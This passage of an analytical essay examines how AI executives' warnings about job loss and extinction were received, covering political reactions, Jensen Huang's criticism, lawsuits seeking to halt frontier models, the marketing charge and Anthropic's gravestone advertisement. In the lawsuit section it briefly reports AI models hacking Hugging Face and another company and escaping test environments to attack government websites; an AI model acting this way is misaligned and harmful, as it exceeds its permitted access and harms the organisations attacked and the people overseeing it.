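Trump's tone then softened, though his policy seems to have changed less. He met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House on 29 September, but *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) describes him ending a press session when a reporter began to challenge him about the word "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation".

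One president's reaction is very weak evidence about how warnings work. Amodei had been warning about jobs for over a year without provoking anything like it. This time he also asked the whole industry to slow down, weeks before an election and soon after AI agents had hacked another company, and any of these could have mattered more than how frightening the essay was. Other politicians reacted in the opposite way. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. News organisations also cover a furious president more than a senator who barely reacts, so cases collected from the news will overstate how common backlash is.

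Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that warnings do damage. He objected to Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs within weeks of its publication (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). In January 2026 he told an interviewer that doom-laden talk was "not helpful" to people, industry or governments, and called the intentions of other chief executives "deeply conflicted" (Windows Central). He also thought that such talk scared people away from investing in ways to make AI safer, according to TechSpot. By May he was accusing some chief executives of a "God complex" and arguing that their warnings could cause shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

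The claim about shortages has some support, since computing enrolment has fallen sharply, though warnings probably explain only part of the fall. The claim about investment fits the facts badly. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars during three years of warnings, and Huang offered no evidence that safety work in particular had suffered. He also had a conflict of interest, because a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Share prices slipped on 14 September as investors considered the possibility of a slowdown.

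Hostility may also change what executives are willing to predict. CTV News describes Huang and Altman stepping back from forecasts of mass unemployment as the public grew angrier about AI and work. If they softened their forecasts because of that anger, the new forecasts are no more reliable than the old ones.

### Anger at the companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite remarks by company leaders, including Amodei and Elon Musk, about AI's potential to destroy civilisation.

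The advocacy groups suing AI companies rely on a California law against unfair competition and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also claim that they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the danger. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, recalls that Amodei once put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Such a statement helps plaintiffs because a company can hardly argue that nobody foresaw the danger when its own chief executive has estimated its probability.

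The warnings probably didn't cause the suit by themselves. The plaintiffs also point to recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight states did so in October, mainly over allegations that ChatGPT had already harmed people, for example by coaching teenagers to hurt themselves. The states would have had those complaints even if no executive had warned of extinction.

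In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This is a far bigger change in behaviour than any that researchers have measured in a survey experiment. But OpenAI's models had hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and Altman was already calling for a slower pace, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuit contributed.

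Lawsuits like this could leave the public knowing less about the danger without reducing it. If an executive's frank estimate can be used as evidence against the company, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates.

Opposition to data centres is a more widespread form of anger at the companies, and it is harder to trace to warnings. The investor Mark Cuban thinks this opposition has causes beyond the data centres themselves. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* quotes his advice that the heads of AI companies should tour the towns that may lose jobs, because it is too late to lecture people on AI's benefits. If he is right, and the anger goes beyond the dislike of local building that Matthew Yglesias describes, forecasts of job loss will make data centres harder to build. Researchers could test this by giving such a forecast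 to a random half of the residents near a proposed site, then asking all the residents whether they want the data centre.

### Refusing to use AI

People who fear AI could also refuse to use it, and distrust is common. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which over three-quarters of Americans trusted it only rarely or sometimes.

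Weekly use of large language models keeps rising, but some people may still be refusing to use them because of warnings. If warnings had put off three adults in a hundred, the overall rise would hide it.

In Merritt and colleagues' experiment, a video about displacement made managers less inclined to adopt AI. This is the clearest evidence that bad news puts people off, and it is better evidence of cause than any of the political cases. But the experiment measured only intentions, and people who say they would rather not use AI may still find that their employer has installed it.

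### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies frighten the public to sell AI. Serazio (2026) sets out this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. AI companies have spent enormous sums on an unproven business that will pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their lives. People will do that only if they think AI is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out civilisation. OpenAI and Anthropic are also considering selling shares to the public, at valuations that only an extraordinary technology would justify.

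Coxon wrote in his resignation post that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies that a warning can describe a real risk and still help sell the product, so he doesn't accuse the warners of lying or assume that they intend their warnings as marketing.

The argument that warnings help sell AI is more convincing for warnings about jobs than for warnings about extinction. A warning that AI could do half of entry-level office work alarms the people who do that work, but it may give employers a reason to buy AI. The German tax advisers in Brüll and colleagues' experiment became more open to AI after learning that machines could do all of a clerk's core tasks. Merritt's managers did the opposite, so such warnings don't reliably sell AI. A risk of extinction is a less obvious reason to buy a product.

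Gioino argues that talk of danger has helped the AI industry with some audiences and hurt it with everyone else. Investors, engineers and corporate buyers take Amodei's warnings as proof of diligence, while the general public learns to associate AI with disaster. Airlines faced the same problem, and by the 1930s they avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work, which might remind people of crashes. Pan Am advertised its security during the hijackings and bomb threats of the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. The industry then stopped using the word "safe".

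The comparison with airlines supports less than Gioino wants it to. Airlines stopped talking about danger in advertisements, but they still brief passengers on safety before every flight. An AI company could follow their example without hiding anything, by moving its warnings from television to technical reports and hearings.

Amodei rejects the idea that talking about risk has turned the public against AI. According to Gioino, he thinks people dislike AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered promised benefits, such as cures for diseases. Neither side has tested its explanation. The experiments slightly favour Amodei's view, since a single warning usually moves opinion only a little, but they can't measure the effect of years of warnings.

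### The advertisement with the gravestones

The argument about marketing peaked over a film that Anthropic released on 9 July 2026. Anthropic announced in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) that it would collect the public's hardest questions about AI and publicly report what it was doing about them. The film, which Anthropic also showed on television during a World Cup quarter-final, opens on a burning house. A voice asks whether anyone can trust AI while software scans the faces in a crowd. Another asks who will hit the brakes if necessary, and the film cuts to a cemetery. About halfway through, the questions turn hopeful, and speakers ask whether AI could make them better teachers or cure diseases.

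Altman wrote that he had thought Anthropic's ad was satire. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, thought the company was feigning concern to look like the good guys. But Fast Company Middle East points out that an advertiser in Anthropic's position would struggle to avoid criticism, because a cheerful film would trivialise the problems and a solemn one looks insincere.

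Opinion was more divided than the mockery suggested. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* (2026) found commenters calling the film "dystopian marketing slop" and others calling it "profoundly beautiful", and noted that Altman runs a rival company. Online comments come from people with strong feelings, so they can't show what the average viewer thought. Researchers could show the film to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone how much they trust Anthropic and fear AI, and whether they would use Claude. If those who saw the film feared AI more but were also more likely to choose Claude, the accusation that the film is marketing would have good support.

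Witte's model gives a reason to expect some hostility and reactance, because the film makes the threat vivid but gives viewers little to do about it beyond sending in a question. But viewers who object that using gravestones to sell software is tasteless may be right.

### Who gains if people believe it?

In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, people read an argument attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, because that went against his own interests. By this logic, a chief executive who calls for rules on his own company should be more believable than one who opposes them.

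Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and treated such calls as a reason for suspicion. Critics who call the warnings marketing think they make AI companies richer, while Trump thinks that acting on them would ruin the companies. Both could be right, since talk of danger might raise a company's share price this year and strict rules might lower its profits later.

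With AI, then, listeners have to guess what the speaker stands to gain or lose, and the guess is seldom simple.

| Speaker and message | Possible gain if people believe it | Possible loss if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI is dangerous, so slow down | A name as the careful company; rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Slower sales; lawsuits that quote him |
| Huang: the warnings are overblown | More chip sales | His reputation, if disaster follows |
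| Coxon: AI could kill us all | Public attention | Future jobs at AI companies |
| Campaign groups: extinction is a real danger | Donations and influence | Hardly anything |

Amodei denies the most damaging accusation in the table, that he wants to control the industry. In a 2025 podcast interview, he was angry at this accusation and at being called a "doomer", and said his father's death had made him want AI's benefits urgently (Fortune, 2025). His account is some evidence of his motives, though people with bad motives also deny having them.

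Speakers can also be biased without being dishonest. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished reporting bias, where speakers don't say what they believe, from knowledge bias, where they sincerely say what they believe but have learned from a lopsided set of facts. The marketing charge is about reporting bias. VandeHei and Allen's account of Anthropic staff fits knowledge bias better. They describe people who work on AI all day and discuss it on evenings and weekends with others who are equally obsessed, so a sincere employee could still overestimate the danger.

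The same staff also know things the public doesn't. VandeHei and Allen point out that the labs work with new models weeks before release and see early data on future ones months ahead. This is the strongest reply to people who wish the companies would stop talking. If a company saw signs of a serious danger and kept quiet to protect sales, most people would think that far worse than an alarming advertisement, much as they condemned tobacco companies for hiding what they knew about cancer. But a shot of a cemetery doesn't tell the public what the company has seen, so this reply doesn't justify it.

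Attacks on the source may also weaken over time. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles from trusted and untrusted sources. At first the trusted sources changed more minds, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers found this effect only under certain conditions. If it holds for AI warnings, calling Amodei a salesman might weaken his warning for a few days but hardly at all after a month.

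### When is it right to frighten people?

Frightening people isn't wrong in itself. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer frightens them, but would fail them by keeping quiet. The usual defence of AI warnings is that people have a similar right to know. They choose degrees, mortgages and governments based on what they expect to happen, so anyone who hides a serious danger from them is partly making those choices for them.

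Some campaigners are still uneasy about this because they don't want to measure success by how many people they frighten. One way to weigh the objection is to compare what a warning costs with what it saves. Suppose a forecast of job loss leads 50 people to spend $20,000 each on retraining, which would save each of them $100,000 if their jobs did disappear. On average, the retraining saves more than it costs only if the chance of job loss is above 20%. If the retraining doesn't help, they lose money however likely job loss is.

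People's right to know doesn't depend entirely on whether warnings do more good than harm. Many patients with an incurable illness want the diagnosis anyway, because they would spend their remaining time differently. But forecasters can usually respect that right without terrifying people with images like a burning house. Huang's complaint that warnings are unhelpful fails for a similar reason, because people deciding how to live also need to know whether the warnings are true.

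A warning becomes manipulative when it works by bypassing people's judgement, and fear makes this easier. In experiments by Das and colleagues, frightened people accepted advice more readily whether the arguments for it were strong or weak. Someone who warns of a danger and also sells the remedy should therefore be especially careful. An AI company comes close to doing both when it shows people gravestones and then presents itself as the responsible choice. In Anthropic's favour, the questions in the film came from members of the public, and the company has promised to admit where it falls short.

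One way to tell an honest frightening forecast from scaremongering is to check whether the forecaster says how uncertain they are. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant a 1% chance or a 50% one, and not everyone who builds AI believes it. The head of Anthropic's alignment-science team gave a probability, which is more informative and lets people judge the forecast fairly if the date passes without a catastrophe.

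Amodei's interest is obvious from his job title, but sponsorship is harder for audiences to notice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views. Sponsorship doesn't make a message false, but viewers who trust the channel should know that a campaign group paid for the episode.

Warnings differ in how much their audience can do about them. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies and governments slow down. Most readers could act on that only by pressing politicians, but viewers of the hard-questions film could do even less.

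A scaremonger could pass all three tests by saying "could" in every sentence, admitting to running an AI company, and recommending a course. Another test is whether the warner says the same thing when exaggeration could be penalised. If Anthropic or OpenAI sells shares to the public, US law will require it to describe the main risks to investors and will penalise misleading statements. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these documents, so a paragraph on catastrophe would be weak evidence that the company took the risk seriously. It would be more revealing if a company whose leaders had warned the public about extinction left that risk out.
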